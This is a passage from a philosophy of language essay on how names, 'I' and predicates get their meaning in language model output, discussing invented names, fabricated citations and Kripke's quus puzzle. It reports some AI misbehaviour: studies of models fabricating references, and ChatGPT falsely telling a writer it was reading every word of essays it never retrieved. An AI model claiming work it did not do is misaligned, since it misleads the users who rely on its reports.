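Cappelen and Dever would ask what the model was trying to do. On their view, it presumably meant Barcelona, because it had the results and was summarizing them, so what it told the user is true. On the most likely reading, they agree with Stone and Stojnić about the truth value and differ only over whether the model has told anyone anything. Both pairs disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about the truth value, although all three pairs would advise the user to read "them" as Barcelona.

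Suppose the user asks who Valencia beat, and the model answers "Real Madrid". By Cappelen and Dever's method, this is some evidence that the model had misread the results and meant Real Madrid all along. If intentions fix what pronouns refer to, its summary was false. If the summary had the Parallel structure, Stone and Stojnić would still count it as true, just as Dr. X's instruction was about Jane. Cappelen and Dever could agree that the words were true and say that what the model meant by them was false.

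## Names a model makes up

A model that prints "Barcelona" may be passing on a name that people used long before language models existed. But a model can also print a name that nobody has used before. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a house out of keyboard characters, make up names for its parts and describe it. The model prints a house of slashes and underscores, introduces "Plim" for the chimney and "Osk" for the door, and adds, "Plim is to the left of Osk." The user can check this against the drawing, so the sentence seems to be true or false. Yet "Plim" can't have come to refer to the chimney through the training text, because the chimney didn't exist until the model drew it.

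Lederman and Mahowald propose a task of this kind as a problem for people who think of language models as a sort of library.

### The library view

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a *cultural technology* that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written without adding ideas of its own. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a position they call *bibliotechnism*, which also denies that models have beliefs, desires or intentions. If bibliotechnism is correct, a model's output, like a photocopy, can have only derivative meaning.

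One objection is that photocopiers don't compose new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from its stock of texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful. "Plato" gets its reference from people's uses of the name, and the sentence's structure comes from the original.

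In a language model, this structure has to be more than grammar, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models also pick up *intelligibility* from their training text. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether different training text would change the output. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. By contrast, a program that picks each word by looking only at the previous one may print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but only "wrote" connects "plays" with "Shakespeare", and they doubt that longer sentences from such a program mean anything as a whole.

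This is a good answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that photocopies are meaningful but don't accept that a model's output is. It explains how a new sentence could inherit its meaning from old ones, as long as each word in it is old.

### Plim and Marion Starlight

"Plim" is a new word, at least as a name for this chimney. Lederman and Mahowald do not report running the drawing task, but they did try an easier one, in which they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

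This example is less convincing than the drawing because most of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. Robespierre was born in Arras and Saint-Just in Decize, but asking the model where Marion Starlight was born might not settle which man the name refers to. A program draws the model's tokens partly at random, so the answer might be Arras in one run and Decize in another. In that case, it is hard to see what could have made the name refer to Robespierre when it first appeared. The drawing has only one chimney, so this problem doesn't arise for "Plim".

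If models have no intentions, perhaps somebody else's intentions give the new name its referent. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

One possible source of a model's meaning is the people whose feedback shapes it in post-training. But Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a model without this training could do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer. Another possible source is the model's builders. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* says a model's meaning comes from their general purposes. However, one team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.

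An invented name might refer because the user intends it to stand for whatever the model describes with it, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that it would refer even without a user's intention. They imagine a machine that feeds random prompts to a model and happens to produce the prompt they used.

They find the appeal to readers the most promising. Cappelen and Dever once proposed that what a text means depends on what its interpreters could come to know from it. But suppose a frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain", and only before rainy nights. An English speaker could use the croak to forecast rain, but the frog would not have said anything about rain.

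The frog is a strong counterexample, but the random prompt is weaker, because a bibliotechnist could say that "Plim" refers when and only when a user has asked for the name.

The bibliotechnist could also appeal to the way English lets us introduce names. In "Call the chimney 'Plim'", every word except "Plim" is already in use. If "the chimney" refers to part of the drawing, the sentence seems to fix what "Plim" stands for, just as "let *n* be the smallest such number" does in a proof. A model could inherit this practice from its training text along with the words. This seems a reasonable explanation of "Plim", but it departs from the standard theory, which requires an intention from whoever introduces a name. It also doesn't help with "Marion Starlight", because the model's output never specifies whom that name is for.

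### Giving the model intentions

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if models have intentions, since we can then explain their new names as we explain people's. They connect this with *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Davidson's version grew out of *radical interpretation*, the attempt to work out from scratch what a stranger believes and means.

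A good explanation, in this sense, lets us easily make accurate predictions about a wide range of situations. We could say an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. If we say a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups. Interpretationists also allow that people can misjudge an explanation. Even if the early chatbot ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, it wouldn't have beliefs, because we could predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table.

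If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably go on to say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights explain these answers completely, but nobody can work the answers out from the weights by hand. We can predict them by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor. Assuming a belief can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

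The same method works for the drawing. If we assume that the model intends "Plim" for the chimney, we can predict that it will describe smoke coming out of Plim and, if asked to remove Plim, reprint the house without a chimney. If such predictions keep coming true, an interpretationist will say that the model has this intention.

One drawback of this solution is that it makes intentions quite easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald accept this and say that on many views, not only interpretationism, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. They add that having them doesn't require consciousness or any particular inner state. Someone who thinks an intention has to be an internal state that causes behaviour will object that predicting a model's behaviour well doesn't show that the model has one. The solution is also incompatible with bibliotechnism, since a model that intends "Plim" to refer to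 the chimney does more than transmit other people's meanings.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names are some evidence that models have attitudes. They have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who accepts that most output is meaningful but denies that the new names refer. On that view, "Plim is to the left of Osk" is neither true nor false, even though the user can check it against the drawing.

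Perhaps naming requires less than an intention. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two claims she finds in Frege and Russell, that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it and that thinking of something requires a way to determine which thing it is. If we kept the first claim and dropped the second, the model would only need to have the chimney in mind to introduce "Plim", which might be possible without a full set of beliefs, desires and plans.

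The model does have some connection with the chimney. The vector at "Plim" takes in information from the characters that make up the drawing, and it would be different if the chimney were on the other side of the roof. But a camera that keeps a face in focus also responds to the face, and we wouldn't normally say it has anyone in mind. Anyone who accepts the weaker requirement needs to explain what the camera lacks. This question is pressing for Pepp because she holds that model output gets its meaning only from the language, and English had no name "Plim" until the model printed one.

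### References to nothing

Unlike "Plim", which has a bearer but no history, other invented names have neither a bearer nor a history. Suppose a user asks why Philip II moved his court to Madrid, and the model answers, "Teodora Ibarrola-Finch showed in 'Wells and Courtiers' that he chose the town for its water." Neither the historian nor the article exists (both were made up for this example).

How often this happens varies widely. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references least often, in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1%. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were to papers that don't exist. Together, the five tested models first released in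 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses.

Newer models can do far better, at least with laws. In *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), models answered questions about Thai court cases from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of Thai statutes, only one of which did not exist, whereas 53.0% of the sections cited by the small open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni were invented. Fable 5.2 may not be as reliable with journal articles, since there are vastly more articles than statutes.

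Frege and Russell disagree about the sentence on Ibarrola-Finch. For Frege, it expresses a thought but has no truth value, because its subject refers to nothing. Russell took ordinary names like "Romulus" to be disguised descriptions. If "Teodora Ibarrola-Finch" is short for "the person who wrote 'Wells and Courtiers'", the sentence is false, for the reason Schüle gives in explaining Russell's treatment of "the present King of France". The claim about the water may still be true, even though nobody called Ibarrola-Finch showed it.

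A reader who tries to look up the article will probably reply, "There is no such article." Replying "No, she didn't show that" would suggest that she had written an article with a different conclusion. Researchers make a similar distinction. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references that get the details of a real paper wrong. Topaz and colleagues checked the journal, year and authors only when the title matched a real paper. This suggests that people first ask whether the paper exists, and only then whether what is said about it is true, which fits Frege better than Russell.

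Frege can also explain why the natural reply, "There is no such article", is true. In *On Concept and Object*, he held that a statement of existence is about a concept, not an object. The reply means that nothing falls under the concept *article called "Wells and Courtiers"*. His theory does worse with the correction "Teodora Ibarrola-Finch doesn't exist". The name refers to nothing, so the sentence should have no truth value. For Russell, it is true because nobody wrote "Wells and Courtiers".

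Frege could rephrase the reader's correction as "Nobody is called 'Teodora Ibarrola-Finch'." If a dentist in Bristol has that name, the rephrased correction is false, even though the reader was right that the historian in the model's answer doesn't exist.

### The dentist in Bristol

The dentist has never written about Philip II. We can ask whether the model's sentence is false about her or isn't about her at all.

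Her case differs from a more common kind of error. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which references fabricated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often combined a real author's name with an invented title. If a model takes the name from texts about a living historian, the name refers to that historian, and the output falsely credits her with an article. Topaz and colleagues found the reverse in nearly half of the references to real papers with working identifiers, where the author list was wrong, typically because invented coauthors followed a correct first author. Some of these coauthors may well share their names with real researchers by chance.

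If the dentist's name is also a coincidence, a description theory implies that the output is not about her, since she didn't write "Wells and Courtiers". But the theory also implies that if an unknown historian had written an article with that title and left it in a drawer, the output would have been about that historian. Kripke objected to a similar result about Sherlock Holmes, arguing that the discovery of a real detective whose adventures matched the stories would not by itself show that Conan Doyle had been writing about him.

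On Kripke's account, the dentist's name refers to her because of a chain of uses that began when her parents named her. No such chain leads to the model's answer. The case is less clear if the training text included her practice's website, because her name then had some effect on the model's weights. We would have to ask whether the model would have printed the same name without that page. If it combined other people's first names and surnames, the chain of uses that began with her parents still doesn't explain the output.

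*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that the speaker's intention selects the meaning of an ambiguous string. If so, a novelist who invented the name would not be referring to the dentist who has that name, because the novelist wouldn't intend to. A model without intentions wouldn't refer to the dentist either, but on this view it wouldn't refer to anyone with any other name.

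The coincidence is most awkward for the view that a model's words get their meaning from the language alone. If people's names are part of English, then English contains exactly one name spelled "Teodora Ibarrola-Finch", and it belongs to the dentist, so the output would be a false statement about her. To avoid this, a defender of the view has to say that the model produced a different word with the same spelling. Defenders needed the same reply for Koch's "Buguhajorishka", and in both cases something besides the language, such as the word's history, would have to determine which word was produced.

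An interpretationist would look at what the model writes next. If it mentioned Bristol or root canals, we might start to think that it had the dentist in mind, but that assumption wouldn't help us predict its output if it went on about royal wells.

Readers may still connect a sentence containing a made-up name with a real person who has that name. In 1908 an English newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up. A barrister named Artemus Jones sued for libel and won, because sensible readers who knew him could take the sketch to be about him, whomever the writer had in mind.

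## The word "I" in a model's sentences

Anyone who doubts that Teodora Ibarrola-Finch exists can look for her. It is harder to know where to look for the referent of "I" when a chatbot, asked how it knows the capital of Spain, answers, "I was trained on text." "Madrid" normally refers to the same city whoever writes it, but the referent of "I" changes with the speaker. The "I" in a model's output therefore can't inherit its referent from the training texts, where most people who wrote "I" were talking about themselves.

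### Kaplan's rule and the answering machine

David Kaplan gave the standard account of words like "I", which philosophers call *indexicals*, in *Demonstratives* (1989). He distinguished an indexical's *character*, the rule for using it that every competent speaker knows, from its *content*, which is what it contributes to a statement on a particular occasion. (*Character* here has nothing to do with characters in a story.) The rule for "I" is that it refers to the agent of the context, normally the person speaking or writing, and its content is that person. If Ana and Luke both say "I live in Madrid", they follow the same rule but make different statements, so one can be true while the other is false.

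Under this rule, the speaker's intentions have little effect on what "I" refers to. A man who thinks he is Napoleon and says "I won the battle of Austerlitz" has said something false about himself, not something true about Napoleon. The rule looks promising for language models, since "I" would refer to whatever produced the sentence, whether or not it had intentions.

But "I" can refer to someone other than the producer of the words. On Kaplan's account, "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, so "I am not here now" should always be false. Suppose Ana records "I am not here now" on her answering machine. A caller who hears the message while Ana is at work hears something true. "Now" stands for the time of the call, when a machine is producing the words, yet "I" still refers to Ana. Stefano Predelli's solution is to interpret the message using the context Ana had in mind when she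 recorded it.

In other cases a convention seems to matter more than anyone's intention. In the sentence "I declare that this information is correct" on a tax form, "I" refers to whoever signs the form, even if she signs without reading it. When an ambassador's interpreter says "I am delighted to be in Madrid", "I" refers to the ambassador. Stone and Stojnić mention a similar puzzle about a bank's form letter, in which "you" refers to a customer the letter's designers never met.

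Under all these conventions, "I" refers to a definite person. English has no settled convention of this kind for chatbots, and there are at least five candidates for what their "I" refers to.

### Five candidates and four sentences

"I" might refer to the trained weights, which thousands of conversations share, or to one running copy, meaning the hardware running the model when the word appears. It might refer to the conversation, meaning the processing of this one exchange on whatever hardware is used. It might also refer to the character the text presents, usually a helpful assistant, or to the company that offers the chatbot.

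"I was trained on text" fits the weights, because training produced them. It doesn't fit the hardware, which only received a copy of the finished weights, the conversation, which began after training ended, or the company, which did the training. The sentence may be true of the assistant character, but only in the way that "I live in Baker Street" is true of Sherlock Holmes.

The "I" in "I said so above" is much better understood as referring to the conversation than to the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and how one processor may handle many conversations at once. The weights are not a good candidate either. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) imagines a user who complains that the chatbot claimed, in another window, to feel happiness just like a human.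 The chatbot could reasonably deny having said this, but the denial is true only if "I" refers only to the present conversation.

In Shanahan's other example, by contrast, "I" has to refer to something that outlasts the conversation. When a user corrects a mistake, a chatbot may answer that it is still learning and that the interaction will help it improve. Any improvement would come from later training. His examples assume a chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations. If it kept notes on its users, denying what it had said in the other window would be less reasonable.

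"I am reading every word" is adapted from a 2025 exchange that Stone and Stojnić discuss. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it assured her that it was reading "every word". It had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. The sentence was false of all five candidates, unless we count whatever the character claims as true in its story. If she had pasted an essay into the chat, the hardware would have processed every word. The weights alone would still have read nothing, since they are only numbers until a computer uses them.

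"I am happy to help" is often just an offer, like the same words on a shop assistant's badge. Taken literally, it fits the assistant character best, because developers design that character to be cheerful. A company can be happy to help in the same sense that it can be pleased to announce a product, but it would normally say "we".

None of the five candidates for what "I" refers to makes all the ordinary sentences literally true. If "I" refers to the weights, the sentence about training is true but the denial about the other window is not. If it refers to the conversation, the reverse holds. If it refers to the character, nearly all the sentences are true, provided that being true in a story is enough.

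### Threads, instances and roles

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls the series of steps that share this memory a *thread*. In the definition that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, each step passes the conversation history to a copy of a model. That copy uses the history as context, which makes it the successor of the previous copy.

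Beckmann and Butlin report why Chalmers rejects the alternatives. A model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware may change from one message to the next. Chalmers also considers the *virtual instance*, one model's processing of one conversation on whatever hardware, but a service may switch models halfway through. He prefers the thread because it continues after the switch, as the conversation does.

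Beckmann and Butlin think switching models mid-conversation matters more than this. As a model works through a conversation, it stores vectors for each token and uses them in later steps. They cite research in which Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude started the next line, which began "His hunger" and ended in "rabbit". A second model that took over after "His hunger" would receive the words but not the stored vectors, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same vectors. They conclude that a conversation with two models hosts two minds in succession, if it hosts minds at all.

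Suppose the second model outputs "I said so above" about something the first model wrote. The sentence is true if "I" refers to the thread and false if it refers to the virtual instance. The stored vectors may well show where one process ends and another begins, but the reference of "I" need not change at that point. When two interpreters take turns, the second can correctly say "as I said earlier" about words the first one spoke, because both are speaking for the same ambassador.

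Congdon extends the idea of switching to two models that could in principle alternate token by token, and he expects that the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist, are no longer than a single token. But each model would still receive the history from the previous one, so Chalmers could extend his definition to count the whole series as one thread. The case is a bigger problem for the virtual instance, because two models would then have produced "I said so above".

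Shanahan compares a model to an actor in improvised theatre, except that the model keeps many possible characters in play at once, and a user can go back and have it continue differently. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't talking about himself, but Shanahan doesn't think a model's "I" must always refer to a character. He thinks it can stand for the underlying model in one sentence and for a single conversation in the next, depending on the context, and that nothing hidden inside the model would show which reading is correct. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, take a similarly flexible view of counting and propose four levels at which we can count models, much as a bookseller can count her books by title or by copy.

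Shanahan's view fits the four sentences well, but it has trouble with a sentence that combines two uses of "I". Stone and Stojnić point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in the first half and an aardvark named Napoleon in the second. Yet "I was trained on text and said so above" sounds normal, even though one "I" is the subject of both verbs.

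We can explain this if the predicate changes meaning while "I" keeps the same referent. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg discussed drivers who say "I am parked out back". The driver isn't parked, but her car is, and "I" refers to her throughout "I am parked out back and in a hurry". Similarly, a conversation might count as "trained on text" because it runs on a model that was. If the weights instead "said so above" because one of their conversations did, they would also have said whatever appeared in the other window, and the chatbot's denial would be false. This modestly favors the conversation over the weights as the referent of "I", at least for chatbots without a lasting memory.

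### Words put in the assistant's mouth

Anyone with access to a transcript can insert a line that the model never produced. If the model then outputs "I said so above" about that line, whether the sentence is true again depends on what "I" refers to. It is false if "I" refers to the weights or to any earlier processing, since neither produced the line, but true if "I" refers to the assistant character, because the line belongs to that character just as a line that an editor adds to Hamlet's part belongs to Hamlet in that edition.

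In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which text models treat as their own. They placed the same text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or an instruction from the operator, whether or not the model had written it. In 13 of 25 models, the activation vectors distinguished text in the assistant's role from the same text in the other roles. Seven of these models also attributed such messages to themselves when asked who wrote them. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in the assistant's role and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

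Li and colleagues then edited the vectors in six of the seven models. When they removed the difference, the models stopped claiming to have written the assistant's messages, and when they added it to a user's message, the models claimed to have written that message more often. The edits also changed which player's part several of the models took in a guessing game. Nobody in the game asked who had written anything, but the right move depended on it.

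These models keep track of a place in the conversation rather than what they produced. This gives some support to the view that "I" refers to the conversation or the character, but it doesn't settle the question. Someone who finds a forged entry in her diary may say "I wrote that", and she will be wrong, because "I" refers to her and she didn't write it. Twelve of the 25 models showed neither the difference nor the recognition. If "I" needed an internal mark of this kind to refer, it would refer in some chatbots' output but not in others', even where the sentences were identical.

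### Whether a company can decide

In *What "I" Means, Technically*, the blogger anotherpanacea calls the chatbot's "I" a design decision. A company could train its model to write "this system" instead. Choosing what "I" refers to is harder, because English already has a rule for that.

A company has more control over a name. Anthropic introduced the name "Claude", much as parents name a child, but people now use it for several things. "Claude was down this morning" is about a service, "Claude set a new record" about a particular model, and "Claude told me that Madrid is the capital of Spain" about an event in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which guides the post-training of its models, as setting out a character and a set of values. This suggests that "Claude" in that document primarily names a character.

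The choice of what "Claude" names can affect whether a sentence is true. Suppose a developer writes "Claude is honest", and a user then tricks the model into lying. If "Claude" names the model, the lie is evidence against the sentence. If it names the character, the developer can say that the model stepped out of character, and hardly any output could show that the sentence was false. But a user who complains that Claude lied to her doesn't have to use the name as the developer does. The reference of "Claude" could shift to whatever most people who use the name are talking about, without anyone deciding that it should, as happened with "Madagascar".

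Users also introduce names of their own. Chalmers, in a passage that Congdon quotes, says he has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity emerged in their conversations with a chatbot. He calls a typical entity of this kind "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin imagine that such a user loses her account, starts again with the same model and gets it to behave like Aura. It seems natural to say that she has to some extent recovered Aura. She has if "Aura" named a stable character that the model can return to, but not if it named the original thread, which is over. She probably never had to choose between these when she introduced the name, so her intention may not settle which one it refers to.

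Even if "Claude" names a character, "I" might not. "I am Claude" may state an identity, as in "The morning star is Venus", or it may be closer to an actor's "I am Hamlet tonight". A company could say in its terms of use that "I" means the company, just as "I" may be defined as the borrower in a loan agreement. This might work for people who accept those terms, but it would not have made ChatGPT's sentence about reading Guinzburg's essays true, because nobody at the company was reading them either.

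### If "I" referred to nothing

Schmidt (2023) considers it a category error to think that we are talking to an entity when we chat with a chatbot (*You've never talked to a language model*). If there is no such entity, perhaps "I" refers to nothing. On Frege's view, "I was trained on text" would then be neither true nor false, like a sentence with an empty name. The same would go for "I am not a human being", which we want chatbots to get right. Stone and Stojnić could then call the claim about reading the essays misleading, but not false.

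If "I" in a model's sentences referred to nothing, "I think that Madrid is the capital of Spain" would have no truth value, but "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could still have one. A reader could also replace "I was trained on text" with "The model that produced this was trained on text", which is true.

Kaplan's rule fails to supply a referent for "I" only when the context has no agent, as when waves happen to leave the marks "I am here" on a beach. With a chatbot, "I" has several candidate referents, but often we don't need to choose between them. "I am not a human being" is true of the weights, the hardware, the conversation, the assistant character and the company. "I grew up in Madrid" is false of all five. Logicians treat vague words in a similar way, counting a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. We need to choose a referent only when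 the sentence is true of some candidates and false of others, as when a chatbot outputs "I said so above" about a line that another model wrote.

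## Predicates: which property a word stands for and what applies it

The sentence "I was trained on text" is true only if "I" refers to something and "was trained on text" stands for something. Frege held that predicates stand for concepts, functions that yield a truth value for every object, but this doesn't explain how a word comes to stand for one concept rather than another. For names, much of the explanation is historical. People called a city "Madrid", others picked up the name from them, and a model may have done so too. A few general words seem to work similarly, and "water" is the one philosophers have debated most.

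### Water on two planets

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and images when they said "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids. The man on Earth would therefore have been wrong to call a glass of XYZ "water".

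Putnam's explanation is close to Kripke's account of names, with samples in place of the name's bearer. People apply "water" to samples and use it for whatever is the same liquid, even if they have no idea what makes it the same. Matching texts from Earth and Twin Earth would produce identical models, as with the two planets whose inhabitants used "Madrid" for different cities, but the writers on Earth drank H₂O and those on Twin Earth drank XYZ. If a model can inherit the reference of "Madrid", it can presumably inherit that of "water" too. It doesn't need to be able to recognize water. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" stood for elms because other speakers could tell them apart.

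Even what we count as "water" apparently depends on our interests as well as on chemistry. Noam Chomsky pointed out that if we dip a tea bag into a cup of tap water, we have a cup of tea. But if the waterworks put tea in the reservoir as a purifier, what comes out of the tap is still water, though a chemist might find no difference between the two liquids.

### Words that nobody introduced with a sample

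Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words like "water" but never restrict their conclusion to these, which invites readers to assume that all words refer in the same way. They agree that every word has a history of use, but doubt that every such history leads back to something in the world. They think that tracing "democracy" or "love" back to its beginnings would lead us to concepts that people use to organize what they feel, know and do.

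Madrid is the capital because Spain's constitution makes it so. Unlike samples of water, capitals share no hidden nature for an expert to discover. "Tall" has no fixed sample because the standard changes with the comparison, as with five-year-old Malik. And two visitors who know the same facts about Madrid may disagree about whether the city is "stunning".

Baggio and Murphy support their doubts with a puzzle about adverbs. When John and James chase each other, John may chase James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. If both descriptions are of a single event, that event is both skilful and not skilful, which is impossible. They conclude that the contrast has more to do with human thinking than with the event. The example isn't decisive, since we could also say there were two chases at once and only James's was skilful. Their question about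 where the history of "skilfully" begins is harder to answer.

Someone who thinks that models inherit reference could reply, as with names, that people settled what "capital" means long before models existed. Baggio and Murphy would reject this because they think that how a word refers depends on the mind of the person using it at the time. On their view, a model without the right mental structures can't get the meaning of "capital" from earlier speakers.

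The way we treat mistakes gives them some support. Luke can be wrong about nearly everything concerning Peano and still refer to him. But if someone keeps calling very short men "tall", we conclude that she doesn't know the word, not that she has surprising beliefs about tall men. So using "tall" seems to require a competence that using "Peano" doesn't. Language models have much of this competence, at least in writing, so the dispute is about whether competence in writing is enough.

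Baggio and Murphy suggest, as a compromise, that an AI's summary of physics articles can be *about* electrons, in that the same text from a person would be about them, even though the AI does not refer to electrons. This may be enough for the subject of a sentence, but it does little for the predicate. "Madrid is stunning" and "Madrid is not stunning" are both about Madrid, so we still need to identify the property that the first attributes to Madrid and the second denies.

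### Wolves, snow and high risk

Samples don't guarantee that a word stands for one definite property. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a simple image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier output "Wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They had built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice, and they showed people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "Wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "Husky". More than a third of them trusted the classifier before they saw an explanation of what it was responding to.

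Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, says that for such a system "wolf" designates snow, and compares the system to W. V. O. Quine's linguist, who has to guess what a word in an unknown language stands for. But if "Wolf" stood for snow, the classifier was right about the husky, since there was snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call that prediction a mistake, which makes sense only if "Wolf" stands for wolves. "Wolf" could also stand for the property of being a wolf in snow, which is what the training examples had in common. The word stands for wolves if we go by what the people who labelled the pictures meant by it, and for snow if we go by what triggers the output.

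*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2024, first published in 2021) raises the same problem with higher stakes. Its main example is the system that outputs "high risk" for Lucie, which in the book is a neural network called SmartCredit that has learned from past cases. Nothing in the network looks like an intention to use "high risk" for a certain property. Cappelen and Dever propose to take theories of reference that philosophers developed for people and remove the human psychology. Where a theory mentions an intention or a perception, we ask what more general role it plays in the theory, and whether something in the machine plays the same role.

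In Kripke's account, someone fixes the reference of a word by deciding to use it for a thing or kind in front of her. This ties the word to a sample, and training on labelled cases might do the same without any such decision in the model. "High risk" would then stand for the property that the borrowers labelled "high risk" were samples of.

Cappelen and Dever recognize that different properties can fit the same labels. Suppose every borrower marked "high risk" in the training data later stopped paying, and all of them also rented their homes and changed jobs often. The verdict on Lucie may be false if the label stands for people who will stop paying, but true, though useless to the bank, if it stands for tenants who change jobs often.

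A language model has an advantage over the wolf classifier because its training text uses "wolf" in sentences about zoos, deserts and fairy tales, which rules out snow as the property the word stands for. More text will rule out more rival properties, but Saul Kripke argued in a book on Wittgenstein that no amount of past use rules out all of them.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is addition. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

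x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit both functions. You said that 20 plus 30 is 50, and 20 quus 30 is also 50. Even 56 quus 56 is 112. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you meant quus by "plus", you should have answered 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks what fact about you made "plus" stand for addition.

We can do the same to any predicate. Let a city be the *quapital* of a country if it is the capital and the country existed before 2026, or if it is the largest port and the country was founded later. Every sentence about capitals written before 2026 is equally correct when read as a sentence about quapitals, so a model's training text from that period can't show whether the model learned to write about capitals or quapitals.

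Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this to language models. A model learns words from a finite record of how people have used them. Success on that record, or on any finite set of test questions, therefore doesn't show that the model has learned one rule rather than another that gives the same answers on those cases. The paper tests whether models can find a rule and keep applying it as the cases become less familiar.

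One test used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a new story with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each:

(347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 205 × 17 = 3,485

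Qwen3-32B got 91.6% of the new problems right and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2% when they only had to solve them. When they had to use their own formulas, their scores fell to 86.9% and 72.0%. Barman and colleagues then widened the range of the numbers in the problems. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had found the right formula, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers and 90 at the most extreme range.

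In another test, the models received a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps, so it must have reached most of those answers another way.

Barman and colleagues trained small models on addition. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, added numbers of that size correctly 94.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits. A model of this kind seems to compute something like quus, with the break at 15 digits instead of at 57. The break isn't inevitable. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, also fell to zero just beyond its limit, but when it received extra information about which digits belong in the same column, it got 72.9% of sums right with 21 or 22 digits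 and 34.2% with 23 or 24.

These are open models, mostly small and well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their scores may not matter for long. The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on the scores anyway, since it would apply equally to a model that added perfectly up to a million digits. And a tired bookkeeper who makes a mistake in a 35-digit sum still means addition by "plus", or her answer wouldn't be wrong. The tests measure how well a model carries out a rule, but they can't by themselves establish what its "+" stands for.

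### What could rule out quus

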